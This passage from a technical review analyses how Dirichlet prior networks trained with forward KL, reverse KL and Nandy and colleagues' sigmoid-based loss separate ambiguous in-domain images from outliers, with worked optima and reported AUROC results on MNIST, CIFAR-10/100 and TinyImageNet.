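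*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies human votes to the decision of how to handle an uncertain input. The in-domain inputs are photographs of faces from the FERPlus dataset, in which annotators often disagree about the emotion. The system should send an ambiguous face to a person for a second opinion, but reject an outlier. A single threshold on uncertainty puts both on the same side, so the proposed system uses one score for data uncertainty and another for unfamiliarity. On a plot of the two scores, faces that annotators disagreed about clustered where data uncertainty was high, and outliers clustered where unfamiliarity was high.

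The two scores don't cleanly separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. The data-uncertainty score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the annotators' disagreement, but the score meant to capture unfamiliarity had one of 0.59. The unfamiliarity score also picked out the most disputed faces with an AUROC of 86%, against 90% for the data-uncertainty score. Faces that people find hard to read tend to get high unfamiliarity scores too, so adding a second score for unfamiliarity doesn't guarantee that it will be unaffected by ambiguity.

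## How Dirichlet prior networks treat ambiguous inputs

A Dirichlet prior network can have the same architecture as an ordinary classifier, with the exponentiated logits as its concentration parameters. The difference is in the loss, which also controls the precision α₀. A single pass gives both a prediction and a measure of spread, without running several models.

To train the precision, Malinin and Gales use example outliers as well as in-domain data. The target for an in-domain example is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of its labelled class. The target for an outlier is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1. The loss adds the two parts:

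L = E_in[D(target for label y, output)] + γ E_out[D(flat Dirichlet, output)]

Here D is a KL divergence between Dirichlets, which has a closed form, and γ is the weight on the outliers.

Training a prior network requires examples of outliers. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated them with factor analysis, a simple statistical model of the digit images, and increased the variance of its hidden variables so that the images fell near the edge of the digit distribution. For CIFAR-10, they used the photographs in CIFAR-100. This kind of training teaches a network to flag inputs outside its training distribution, which can include inputs that its labels still fit. For example, the MNIST network also learned to flag images from Semeion, another set of handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network's entropy. Semeion digits differ from MNIST mainly in having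 no empty border, and they still have valid labels, so a user might not want the system to reject them.

In the later version of the method, the in-domain target has the parameter β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, with β usually set to 100. If the only classes are 4 and 9, a clear 4 has the target (101, 1).

Dirichlet prior networks have no separate target for ambiguous inputs. Scrawls that could be a 4 or a 9 appear in the training data with one label or the other, so their targets are sometimes in one corner and sometimes in the opposite one. This causes no trouble with ordinary cross-entropy, because averaging the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the correct probabilities (0.5, 0.5). With Dirichlet targets, however, the result of averaging depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

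### The forward KL loss

The 2018 loss uses the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ output). Let Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) be the target for label c, and p(c | x) the true label distribution. The average loss at an in-domain input x is

Σ_c p(c | x) KL(Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ‖ output) = KL(Σ_c p(c | x) Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ‖ output) + constant

The constant depends only on the targets, so the network is in effect fitting the mixture on the right, which has a peak in the corner of every plausible label. If one label dominates, the mixture has one significant peak and a Dirichlet can fit it well. If the labels conflict, a single Dirichlet can't reproduce several sharp peaks. The forward divergence heavily penalizes an output with almost no density where the target has some, so the best compromise is an output that spreads across all the peaks. Malinin and Gales identified this problem themselves in 2019.

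Ulmer and colleagues annotate this derivation and report the effect on ambiguous inputs as a claim. A two-class calculation confirms it. The forward divergence is smallest when the output has the same average log-probabilities as the target:

ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) = E_target[ln μₖ]

where ψ is the digamma function. Suppose a scrawl has the label 4 half the time and the label 9 the other half, so the targets are (101, 1) and (1, 101). By symmetry the best output has the form (a, a), and the condition becomes

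ψ(a) − ψ(2a) = [ψ(101) + ψ(1)]/2 − ψ(102) ≈ −2.60

The solution is a ≈ 0.21, which concentrates the density at both ends, as if the scrawl were either certainly a 4 or certainly a 9. The intended output was a narrow peak at the midpoint between the two labels.

The same condition gives the best output for a scrawl with the label 4 nine times out of ten:

| Input | Best output under forward KL | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
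|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | (101, 1) | 102 | 0.004 | −3.6 |
| Scrawl, labels split 90/10 | (0.61, 0.19) | 0.80 | 0.29 | −2.2 |
| Scrawl, labels split 50/50 | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.46 | −1.9 |
| Outlier | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.19 | 0 |

Mutual information ranks both scrawls as more out-of-distribution than the outlier. Draws from a Dirichlet with parameters (0.21, 0.21) mostly look like predictions from two confident models that disagree, and mutual information measures that disagreement. Even when only one label in ten conflicts, the precision falls from 102 to 0.8.

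Differential entropy is highest for the flat Dirichlet, so as long as outliers get flat outputs, it still ranks them above in-domain inputs, however badly the loss distorts the in-domain outputs.

The loss also distorts the mean, so the predicted probability of a 4 for the 90/10 scrawl is 77% instead of 90%. The most common label still gets the highest probability, because the right-hand side of the condition increases with p(k | x). A network at the exact optimum would therefore predict the same class as an ideal classifier, though with less margin for error.

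Malinin and Gales stress that the forward divergence is still a sensible choice when the correct Dirichlet for each input is known, or when there are samples from it, such as the predictions of an ensemble. The problem arises when each example has only one label and training builds a sharp target around it.

### The noisy MNIST result

These optima suggest an explanation for the odd result on noisy MNIST digits, where differential entropy and mutual information from the same prior network disagreed. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, on pixel values that run from −1 to 1, so many digits must have become hard to read. Malinin and Gales report the following AUROCs for separating MNIST from Omniglot:

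| Model and score | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Prior network, entropy | 100.0% | 51.8% |
| Prior network, mutual information | 99.5% | 22.3% |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The three results for the noisy prior network fit the calculation. Entropy separates noisy digits from foreign characters at close to chance level, as expected if both get fairly flat mean probabilities. Mutual information does well below chance, with the noisy digit scoring higher than the foreign character in about 78% of random pairs. Differential entropy separates the two almost perfectly.

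The dropout result is a useful control because its scatter comes from switching units off at random, not from a Dirichlet target. Its mutual information stayed well above chance on the same noisy images, so noise alone doesn't necessarily reverse the ranking.

The targets in this experiment differed slightly from (101, 1). Malinin and Gales set a target precision (1,000 for MNIST) and smoothed the target mean by giving each wrong class a small probability ε. Without smoothing, the wrong classes would need concentration parameters of zero, which a Dirichlet doesn't allow. With two classes and ε = 0.01, the targets would be (990, 10) and (10, 990). The best output for an even split is then about (0.24, 0.24), with a mutual information of 0.44, so smoothing barely helps. With ten equally likely classes and the same ε, the mutual information is 0.83 for the ambiguous input and 0.37 for the outlier.

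The AUROCs alone don't prove that the network's outputs had this shape, but it is hard to see what else would make two scores from the same network disagree so sharply. The result also shows that the forward loss is usable with the right score. Someone who trained a prior network this way but monitored its mutual information, the more familiar measure, would have misrouted the noisy digits.

### The reverse KL loss

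In 2019, Malinin and Gales proposed swapping the two arguments and minimizing KL(output ‖ target). The targets now enter the loss through the average of their log-densities. Apart from a normalizing constant, the log-density of a Dirichlet is linear in its concentration parameters, so a weighted average of several log-densities belongs to a single Dirichlet with averaged parameters:

Σ_c p(c | x) KL(output ‖ Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾)) = KL(output ‖ Dir(β̄)) + constant, with β̄ₖ = Σ_c p(c | x) βₖ⁽ᶜ⁾

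With β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for the others, the averaged target is

β̄ₖ = 1 + β p(k | x)

Since the label probabilities sum to one, the precision of this target is β + K for every in-domain input, clear or ambiguous, and the label distribution affects only its mean.

For the scrawl that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the best output is now (51, 51), a narrow peak at the midpoint. Its mutual information is 0.005, compared with 0.004 for a clear digit and 0.19 for an outlier. For the 90/10 scrawl, the best output is (91, 11), which gives the 4 a probability of 89%.

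The same averaging applies where in-domain data and training outliers overlap. Let r be the weighted share of in-domain density at x, as in the optimum of outlier exposure, but with γ as the weight on the outliers. Averaging in the flat target gives

αₖ = 1 + rβ p(k | x), and so α₀ = K + rβ

The precision therefore depends only on r. Under outlier exposure, a clear input with r = 0.5 got the same output as an ambiguous in-domain input with its top label at 55%. With ten classes and β = 100, the reverse KL loss gives the clear input a precision of 60 and the ambiguous one a precision of 110. In theory, this solves the problem of ambiguous inputs, but only relative to the outliers used in training, because the loss does not constrain inputs unlike anything in either training set.

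Malinin and Gales also show why the reverse loss needs no extra cross-entropy term. For large concentration parameters, ψ(α) is close to ln α, so the loss is approximately β times the ordinary cross-entropy, plus terms that push the precision towards β + K. Minimising this loss therefore trains classification and precision at the same time.

An engineer chooses the constant precision, so it doesn't measure how much evidence the network has. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that the best output under the reverse divergence doesn't depend on the number of training examples. In the example above, the best precision for a digit is 102 whether the training set contains a thousand digits or a million. Their result covers a wide family of losses, including some for Dirichlet models trained without outliers.

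Shen and colleagues conclude that such models are better understood as outlier detectors than as general measures of uncertainty. This criticism is fairly mild if the goal is to find outliers, since a detector should give all in-domain inputs the same score. But it means that a model at the optimum won't flag an unusual style of seven that appears only twice in the training data.

### How the two losses perform

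Malinin and Gales compared the losses on their three overlapping clusters, with training outliers in a thin shell around the data. Both losses used β = 100 and weighted the outliers and the in-domain data equally.

With the forward loss, total uncertainty was as high along class boundaries as outside the data. Expected data uncertainty was the same throughout the in-domain region, although the true label distribution varied widely there. Mutual information was higher on the boundaries than outside the data, as the two-class calculation predicts. With the reverse loss, expected data uncertainty was highest where the classes overlapped, and mutual information was low inside the data and high outside.

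Differential entropy separated the data from the surroundings under both losses, but under the reverse loss it also rose where the classes overlapped. Malinin and Gales suggest that it then measures total uncertainty. The two-class optimum gives some support to this reading, since differential entropy is −3.6 for a clear digit, −1.6 for an even split and 0 for an outlier. Differential entropy is therefore the safe choice after forward training, while mutual information or precision is a purer measure of distributional uncertainty after reverse training.

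On real images, Malinin and Gales trained five networks of each kind without any auxiliary cross-entropy term. The average classification errors were:

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary network | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 4.3% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.0% | 14.7% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.4% | – | 28.1% |
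| TinyImageNet | 200 | 41.7% | – | 40.3% |

They give no forward results for the last two datasets and describe training with that loss on many classes as difficult.

The forward loss can probably achieve a lower error on CIFAR-10 than 14.7%. Malinin and Gales trained their 2018 network with an added cross-entropy term, and its error was 8.5%. In a separate implementation, Nandy and colleagues measured errors of 11.7% for the forward loss and 9.4% for the reverse loss, so the reverse loss still did better, but by a different margin. Their ordinary network had a lower error than either, 5.9%, but they trained it with an optimizer that they couldn't get to work for the prior networks.

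The forward optimum ranks the classes correctly, so the extra errors must occur because training doesn't reach that optimum or because the network generalizes less well. The distorted mean plausibly contributes, because when the best output turns a 90/10 split into 77/23, a smaller error in the logits is enough to change the prediction.

The reverse loss also improved outlier detection, though by less than one might expect from the synthetic data. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales found that the AUROC of mutual information rose from 97.8% to 98.2% with house numbers as outliers, from 91.6% to 95.7% with photographs of scenes, and from 92.4% to 95.7% with TinyImageNet. One would expect a modest gain on a dataset with few ambiguous images, because the two losses have nearly the same targets there.

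The reverse loss also had a clear failure. A network trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the training outliers, separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 57.8%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 76.5% without training on any outliers. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier's poor performance on CIFAR-100 and the choice of training outliers, not to the loss. They may be right, but a user who has to choose the outliers in advance risks similarly poor detection whatever the cause.

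### Do ambiguous inputs still get flatter outputs?

Nandy and colleagues argued in 2020 that the reverse loss still leaves ambiguous inputs hard to tell from outliers. They split the loss into a part that always favours flatter outputs and a part that raises the concentration parameters. The second part has a total weight of β, divided among the classes in proportion to p(k | x). All of this weight goes to one class when the input is clear, but it is spread over several when the input is ambiguous. In their view, the ambiguous input therefore gets a flatter output that resembles the target for outliers.

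They illustrate this with the earlier pair of Dirichlets, (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and (34, 34, 34). Both have the same precision, but the second, which is the ambiguous one, has twelve times the mutual information.

The example doesn't describe what the loss asks for. At the optimum each parameter is 1 + β p(k | x), which can't be below 1, so a value of 0.01 never occurs. With three classes and β = 100, the best outputs compare as follows:

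| Input | Best output under reverse KL | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (101, 1, 1) | 0.0082 | −7.3 |
| Evenly ambiguous | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 0.0096 | −3.5 |
| Outlier | (1, 1, 1) | 0.27 | −0.7 |

The difference in mutual information shrinks from twelvefold to less than a fifth. The ambiguous output is flatter than the clear one by differential entropy but still far from the outlier's, and the two in-domain inputs have nearly the same mutual information. The objection would therefore fail if networks reached this optimum.

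It has to rest on how trained networks behave, and there the evidence is better. Nandy and colleagues measured how well the scores of a network trained with the reverse loss separate misclassified in-domain images from correctly classified ones:

| Dataset | Maximum probability | Mutual information | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
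| TinyImageNet | 81.9% | 72.2% | 70.2% |

These values are AUROCs, and a high value in the last two columns is a bad result for a score meant to respond only to outliers. The precision results are the strongest evidence, because at the optimum every in-domain input has the same precision, so this score should be no better than chance at finding errors. The mutual information results are weaker evidence, because even at the optimum mutual information is slightly higher for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones, and AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the size of the difference.

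The 2018 experiments already showed a sign of this problem. Malinin and Gales found that differential entropy, their preferred score for outliers, detected misclassified images with an AUROC of 92.9% on MNIST and 90.9% on CIFAR-10. They were looking for a good error detector and noted that maximum probability did better, but the figures also show that differential entropy responds strongly to difficult in-domain images.

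Nandy and colleagues also compared these images with actual outliers. They paired each image's maximum probability with the logarithm of its negated differential entropy, then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pairs from each of three groups: correctly classified images, misclassified images and outliers. Measured by the KL divergence from each in-domain group to the outliers, the misclassified images were much closer to the outliers than the correctly classified ones were. For CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet as the outliers, the divergence was 12.6 for correctly classified images and 1.4 for misclassified ones. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 6.6 and 1.8. Including maximum probability exaggerates this closeness, because it would bring misclassified images and outliers together under any loss.

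A misclassified image also may not be ambiguous. Some photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set may look more like the CIFAR-100 images used as training outliers. For these, r is below 1 and a lower precision is correct.

Results with the forward loss give another reason to doubt the explanation from Nandy and colleagues. If the shape of the loss were responsible, the forward loss should be far worse, because its best precision collapses as soon as labels conflict. But using precision to detect errors on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 88.0% after forward training and 88.7% after reverse training. Whatever lowers the precision of difficult images seems to affect both losses about equally.

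One possible cause is the way the network interpolates. Each training photograph has only one label, so the network never sees conflicting targets for the same image. Its output for an ambiguous test image depends on what it learned from clear ones. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's features. If a scrawl's features lie halfway between those of a clear 4 and a clear 9, its logits are the average of theirs, and its concentration parameters are the geometric mean:

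√(101 × 1) ≈ 10

The output is then (10, 10) instead of (51, 51), and the precision is 20 instead of 102. With ten classes and features midway between all of them, each parameter would be about 1.6, for a total of 16, which is much closer to the outlier's 10 than to the intended 110. A network could therefore match every training target exactly and still give nearly flat outputs for ambiguous inputs. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the choice of loss made so little difference on CIFAR-10. It would also mean that the 2020 diagnosis was right about the symptom but wrong about the cause.

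### The effect of the number of classes

Even the exact optimum becomes less useful as the number of classes grows. The best precision is β + K for an in-domain input and K for an outlier, so their ratio is 1 + β/K. With β = 100, the figures are:

| Classes | Precision, in-domain / outlier | Mutual information, clear | Mutual information, evenly ambiguous | Mutual information, outlier | Highest possible class probability |
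|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 / 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 99% |
| 10 | 110 / 10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 92% |
| 100 | 200 / 100 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 / 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 9% |

With two classes, an outlier has forty times the mutual information of an ambiguous input, but with a hundred classes it has less than twice as much. The gap shrinks because of the parameters of 1 for the wrong classes. Each is negligible by itself, but 99 of them add up to almost as much as the 101 for the correct class. They also limit the network's confidence, so at the optimum for a hundred classes, it gives the correct label of a perfectly clear image a probability of only 51%.

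Nandy and colleagues also extend their example to a hundred classes and report a mutual information of 0.02 for the confident Dirichlet and 0.23 for the ambiguous one. The 0.23 matches the optimum, but the 0.02 again relies on tiny parameters for the wrong classes, and the true optimum for a clear input is 0.21. So adding classes moves both clear and ambiguous inputs towards the outliers, whereas the example suggests that it separates them from each other.

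A perfectly trained network would still separate the groups, since a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly. But a real network's precision varies from image to image, and this variation is much more likely to make the groups overlap when the ratio is two than when it is 51. Increasing β along with K could restore the ratio, but a hundred classes would need β = 5,000 to match the two-class case. Nandy and colleagues report that larger values of β make the network harder to optimize. They used β = 100 for CIFAR-100, as did Malinin and Gales.

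The detection results of Nandy and colleagues are consistent with this weakness. They compared a prior network trained with the reverse loss with outlier exposure, using the same network architecture and the same training outliers:

| In-domain data | Test outliers | Reverse KL, maximum probability | Reverse KL, mutual information | Reverse KL, precision | Outlier exposure, maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
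| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | TinyImageNet | 97.5% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet | 81.2% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 91.3% |

With 200 classes, precision was a worse detector than the maximum probability of the same network. Outlier exposure did better in every row, although its optimum mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity, while the optimum of the reverse loss separates them. These test sets don't single out ambiguous images, so they barely test the prior network's theoretical advantage. They do show that the advantage comes with worse performance on ordinary images, especially when there are many classes.

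Nandy and colleagues responded by changing the target for outliers. A flat Dirichlet lies between one with a sharp central peak and one with its density concentrated at the corners of the simplex. They therefore train the network to concentrate density at the corners for outliers, which is further than a flat Dirichlet from the outputs that ambiguous inputs tend to get.

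## Training outliers towards a sharp distribution with many peaks

A Dirichlet concentrates in the corners of the simplex when all its parameters are below 1. Its density contains a factor μₖ^(αₖ − 1) for each class, and when αₖ is below 1, that factor grows without limit as μₖ approaches zero. The density is therefore highest in the corners, where all but one of the probabilities are close to zero. As with (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) earlier, each draw usually makes one class almost certain.

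Taken literally, this is an odd output for a shoe, because it would mean that the shoe is certainly one of the digits and only which digit is unknown. It makes more sense if the Dirichlet parameters are read as counts of observations. Suppose there are three classes with a parameter of 0.0067 each. The precision is then 0.02, or a fiftieth of one observation, and a single label would raise the probability of its class to about 99%. Starting from the flat Dirichlet, a single label would raise it only to 50%. A distribution with its peaks at the corners therefore represents even weaker evidence than the flat one.

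The forward KL loss wrongly produces a distribution with sharp peaks at the corners for ambiguous inputs. Its best output for an evenly ambiguous scrawl was (0.21, 0.21). Nandy and colleagues needed a loss that produces this distribution for outliers but not for ambiguous inputs.

### The terms of the loss

Nandy and colleagues dropped the target Dirichlets and trained the mean and the precision with separate terms. For an in-domain example with label y, and for a training outlier, the losses are

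L_in = −ln P_y − (λ_in/K) Σₖ sigmoid(zₖ)

L_out = −(1/K) Σₖ ln Pₖ − (λ_out/K) Σₖ sigmoid(zₖ)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The total loss is the average of L_in over in-domain examples plus γ times the average of L_out over outliers.

The first term in each line is a cross-entropy that trains the mean of the Dirichlet towards the correct label for in-domain examples and towards equal probabilities for outliers. If λ_in and λ_out are both zero, only these terms remain and the total is the outlier exposure loss.

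The second terms control the precision. A positive λ_in rewards high logits for in-domain examples, whatever their labels, and a negative λ_out penalizes high logits for outliers. Nandy and colleagues aim for logits of roughly +5 and −5. With three classes, the ideal outputs would be:

| Input | Logits | Each concentration parameter | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
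| Evenly ambiguous | (5, 5, 5) | 148 | 445 | 0.002 | −4.9 |
| Outlier, flat output | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.27 | −0.7 |
| Outlier, corner output | (−5, −5, −5) | 0.0067 | 0.02 | 1.08 | −284 |

All three have the same class probabilities but different mutual information, which is close to its maximum of ln 3 (about 1.10) for the corner output.

Differential entropy now ranks outliers the wrong way round, because it is low wherever the density is concentrated, whether in the corners or the centre. Flagging low values instead doesn't help, because clear inputs also have concentrated densities. Differential entropy is the best score after forward KL training, but it is useless here, and mutual information or precision is a better choice.

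Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the class probabilities. If a network gives an outlier the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), its mutual information is at most 0.11, however low the logits fall. Precision is not limited in this way, so it can still reveal an outlier that the network labels confidently.

### Why the loss uses a sigmoid

Rewarding or penalizing the precision α₀ directly would be simpler, but its gradient varies too much with the logits. The precision is a sum of exponentials, and the derivative of exp(z) is exp(z), which is 148 at a logit of +5 and 0.0067 at −5. For in-domain inputs, the reward would grow faster as the logits rose, until the cross-entropy became negligible and accuracy suffered. In practice, Nandy and colleagues found that the training loss became undefined. For outliers, the same term would barely push the logits down once they were negative.

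The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at zero and about 0.007 at both +5 and −5. It therefore raises or lowers logits with equal strength and has little effect beyond the intended range, where the cross-entropy mainly determines how the logits change.

Nandy and colleagues call the sigmoid term an approximation to the precision. A conference reviewer plotted the exponential and the sigmoid and objected that they are not alike. At −5 the two are almost equal (0.0067 for both), but at +5 they are 148 and 0.99. After Nandy and colleagues replied, the reviewer accepted a weaker justification, that the functions agree for negative logits and that for positive logits it is enough that both increase. Another reviewer still saw no reason to bound each logit separately instead of bounding the precision. This objection seems fair, but either version would raise the logits of in-domain inputs and lower those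 of outliers.

### Fractional targets under the reverse KL loss

A smaller change would be to keep the reverse KL loss and give outliers a fractional target such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Nandy and colleagues considered targets with τ + 1 for every class, where τ = 0 gives the flat Dirichlet of Malinin and Gales. When τ is between −1 and 0, the part of the loss that contains the target rewards both high precision and low individual parameters. These conflict because the precision is the sum of the parameters, so they conclude that the parameters could take uncontrolled values. They report that their experiments confirmed this.

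Their argument sets aside the loss's differential entropy term. The full loss is a KL divergence, so a network that could match the target exactly would have a well-defined optimum. The difficulty lies with networks that fall short of it. The divergences from three possible outputs to the target (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) are:

| Output for an outlier | Meaning | KL(output ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | central peak | 4.9 |
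| (1, 1, 1) | flat | 2.3 |
| (100, 0.1, 0.1) | near certainty about one class | 1.9 |

A confident wrong answer is closer to the target than a flat output is. The reverse divergence heavily penalizes an output that puts density where the target has little, but only lightly penalizes one that covers just one of the target's peaks. A network that confidently classifies a dog as a truck already covers one peak, so becoming unsure reduces the loss less than it should. A separate cross-entropy term penalizes the same mistake heavily because it requires equal class probabilities for outliers.

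### Raising or lowering all the logits together

The precision terms can do their work through the constant that cross-entropy leaves free, by shifting all the logits together. At an input x, where in-domain examples have density p_in(x) and training outliers have density p_out(x), the two precision terms together contribute

−[λ_in p_in(x) + γ λ_out p_out(x)] × (1/K) Σₖ sigmoid(zₖ)

If the bracket is positive, the loss falls when all the logits rise together, and if it is negative, when they drop together. The ideal class probabilities are the same as under outlier exposure, but the direction of the shift also indicates whether λ_in p_in(x) is larger than γ |λ_out| p_out(x). The network that predicts the class therefore also makes a yes-or-no decision on whether x is in-domain. A fully ambiguous digit and a shoe would get the same class probabilities, but the digit's logits would rise and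 the shoe's would fall.

The formula also explains the choice of signs. If λ_in and λ_out are both positive, the bracket is positive everywhere, and the loss rewards high logits for outliers too. The outliers' logits may rise more slowly because their weight is smaller, but the two groups stay apart only because training is limited in length. Nandy and colleagues give the example of (10, 10, 10) for an ambiguous input and (3, 3, 3) for an outlier, which have mutual information of 0.03 and 0.10. If λ_in is zero and λ_out is negative, no term keeps the logits of in-domain inputs high, so the network could lower them for every input. Nandy and colleagues report that this setting doesn't produce the intended outputs either.

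The loss has no finite optimum, since a larger shift always lowers it a little more. The precision a network reaches depends on how long it trains and on other penalties, such as weight decay. Reverse KL training, by contrast, sets a fixed target for the precision.

The shift is closely related to the energy score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with energy margins that likewise raise the logits for in-domain inputs and lower them for outliers. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2023) later used the link between energy and concentration parameters to build a Dirichlet network. A reviewer of Nandy and colleagues' paper thought the method was closer to outlier exposure with an added penalty on the logits than to a Dirichlet method. That description fits the loss, which can be written without a Dirichlet. The Dirichlet provides mutual information as a score and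 a reason to make logits negative.

Lowering the logits of outliers could also help with the interpolation problem suggested earlier, though this too is a conjecture about how trained networks behave. In the ten-class example, logits of −5 would lower the outlier's precision from 10 to 0.07, far below the ambiguous image's precision even if that were still only 16.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Nandy and colleagues tested the loss with VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights, and averaged the results over three training runs. Networks that learned the CIFAR-10 classes used CIFAR-100 as training outliers, and vice versa. The test outliers came from other datasets.

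The most informative comparison is CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, because there the reverse KL loss had left plenty of room for improvement:

| Training | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | mutual information | 83.8% |
| Outlier exposure | maximum probability | 89.5% |
| New loss, positive λ_out | mutual information | 92.2% |
| New loss, λ_out = 0 | mutual information | 93.6% |
| New loss, negative λ_out | mutual information | 94.5% |

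The full method beats reverse KL by 10.7 points, but the gain is already 8.4 points with a positive λ_out, which should leave outliers looking like ambiguous inputs. Setting λ_out to zero raises the gain to 9.8 points. Pushing outliers into the corners, the idea that gives the method its name, adds the last 0.9. With three runs per setting, those 0.9 points could partly be chance, and one reviewer asked for more runs.

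Nandy and colleagues also changed λ_in when they compared positive and negative λ_out. They used a λ_in of 1.5 with the positive setting and 0.5 with the negative one, so the 2.3-point difference in results may partly reflect the weight on in-domain examples.

Most of the improvement probably comes from how the new loss treats in-domain inputs. It no longer uses parameters of 1 for wrong classes. Under reverse KL, those parameters narrow the gap between in-domain inputs and outliers when there are many classes. If an ambiguous input with a hundred possible classes reaches logits of +5, its mutual information is 0.003, while a flat output has 0.42. Even an outlier with a flat output would then be easy to detect, so moving it to a corner can't improve detection much. This would explain why the three versions of the new loss perform similarly.

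A reviewer of the submitted paper had raised a related doubt. The new loss differs from reverse KL in several ways, including the return of an ordinary cross-entropy term, so a better AUROC doesn't show that ambiguous inputs were the original problem. The results for positive and zero λ_out strengthen that doubt.

The five-point advantage over outlier exposure is also hard to interpret, because Nandy and colleagues scored outlier exposure only by maximum probability. Another reviewer pointed out that outlier exposure's logits define a precision too. Outlier exposure doesn't train that precision, so it might be a poor score, but without measuring it we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the loss and how much from the choice of score.

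### Misclassified images

Nandy and colleagues also repeated their measurement of the KL divergence between misclassified in-domain images and outliers. Replacing the reverse KL loss with the new loss raised the divergence from 1.4 to 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.8 to 44.5 for CIFAR-100.

If both groups had the same spread, a divergence of 1.4 would roughly correspond to an AUROC of about 88%, and 2.1 to about 93%. At 44.5, the groups would hardly overlap. The improvement is therefore modest on CIFAR-10 and very large on CIFAR-100.

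The CIFAR-100 figure probably overstates the practical benefit, though the direction of the change is more trustworthy. One of the two scores behind the figure, the logarithm of the negated differential entropy, responds strongly when parameters fall below 1. In the three-class example, it is 1.6 for the ambiguous input and 5.6 for the outlier. The divergence also grows when the outliers' scores cluster tightly, even if their average stays the same. The appendix prints the divergence formula without its logarithm. This may be a misprint, but if the calculation also lacked the logarithm, the values would not be KL divergences.

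This result is still the most relevant to the method's purpose, because the ordinary AUROC tests mix all in-domain images together. A more direct test would have measured the AUROC between outliers and ambiguous images, identified by disagreement among human annotators. Nandy and colleagues did use a synthetic dataset with overlapping classes, where the location of the ambiguity is known. A reviewer asked them to show on this dataset that the reverse KL loss fails for ambiguous points, since their mathematical argument alone didn't establish this.

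The new loss did not make the network better at separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones. Two reviewers of the paper by Nandy and colleagues observed that its results on this task were at best comparable with those of earlier methods, and one saw a significant drop in some cases. Nandy and colleagues replied that the measure in their main table, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on how many errors each network makes, and that AUROC is fairer. The reviewer asked why they had then used the first measure, but accepted new results showing that the class probabilities had become better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual frequency of correct answers.

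The lack of a gain isn't a serious defect, because people usually detect mistakes by maximum probability, and the new loss trains the class probabilities towards the same optimum as outlier exposure. Another reviewer noticed a more practical omission. The paper gives no rule for deciding whether an uncertain input is ambiguous or an outlier, so a user would have to set one threshold on mutual information or precision and another on maximum probability.

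### Similar outliers in training and testing

The loss teaches a network to recognize the outliers it sees in training, so the tests are easier if the test outliers resemble them. One of the test sets, STL-10, has this problem. Stanford University, which hosts the dataset, says it was inspired by CIFAR-10, and nine of the ten classes match. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, lists the classes airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Academic Torrents, a site that distributes datasets, STL-10 has the same classes, except that "automobile" is called "car" and "monkey" replaces "frog".

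A network that classifies CIFAR-100 was trained with CIFAR-10's cats, ships and trucks as outliers, so STL-10 mostly tests whether it also flags them in photographs from another source. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10, however, nine tenths of the STL-10 "outliers" belong to one of its classes. A high AUROC there means that the network flags a sharper or differently processed photograph of a cat, which many users wouldn't want.

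A reviewer also noted that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of tiny images, and asked whether house numbers or random noise would work as training outliers. Nandy and colleagues had argued that a binary in-or-out classifier may be unsuitable because nobody knows in advance what the outliers will look like, but their own method is open to the same criticism, as another reviewer pointed out.

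### Retina photographs from unfamiliar clinics

A later study by the same researchers, *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2021), shows how much the choice of training outliers matters. They trained networks on 89,413 retina photographs from Singapore's national screening programme to decide whether a patient's eye disease was serious enough for a referral.

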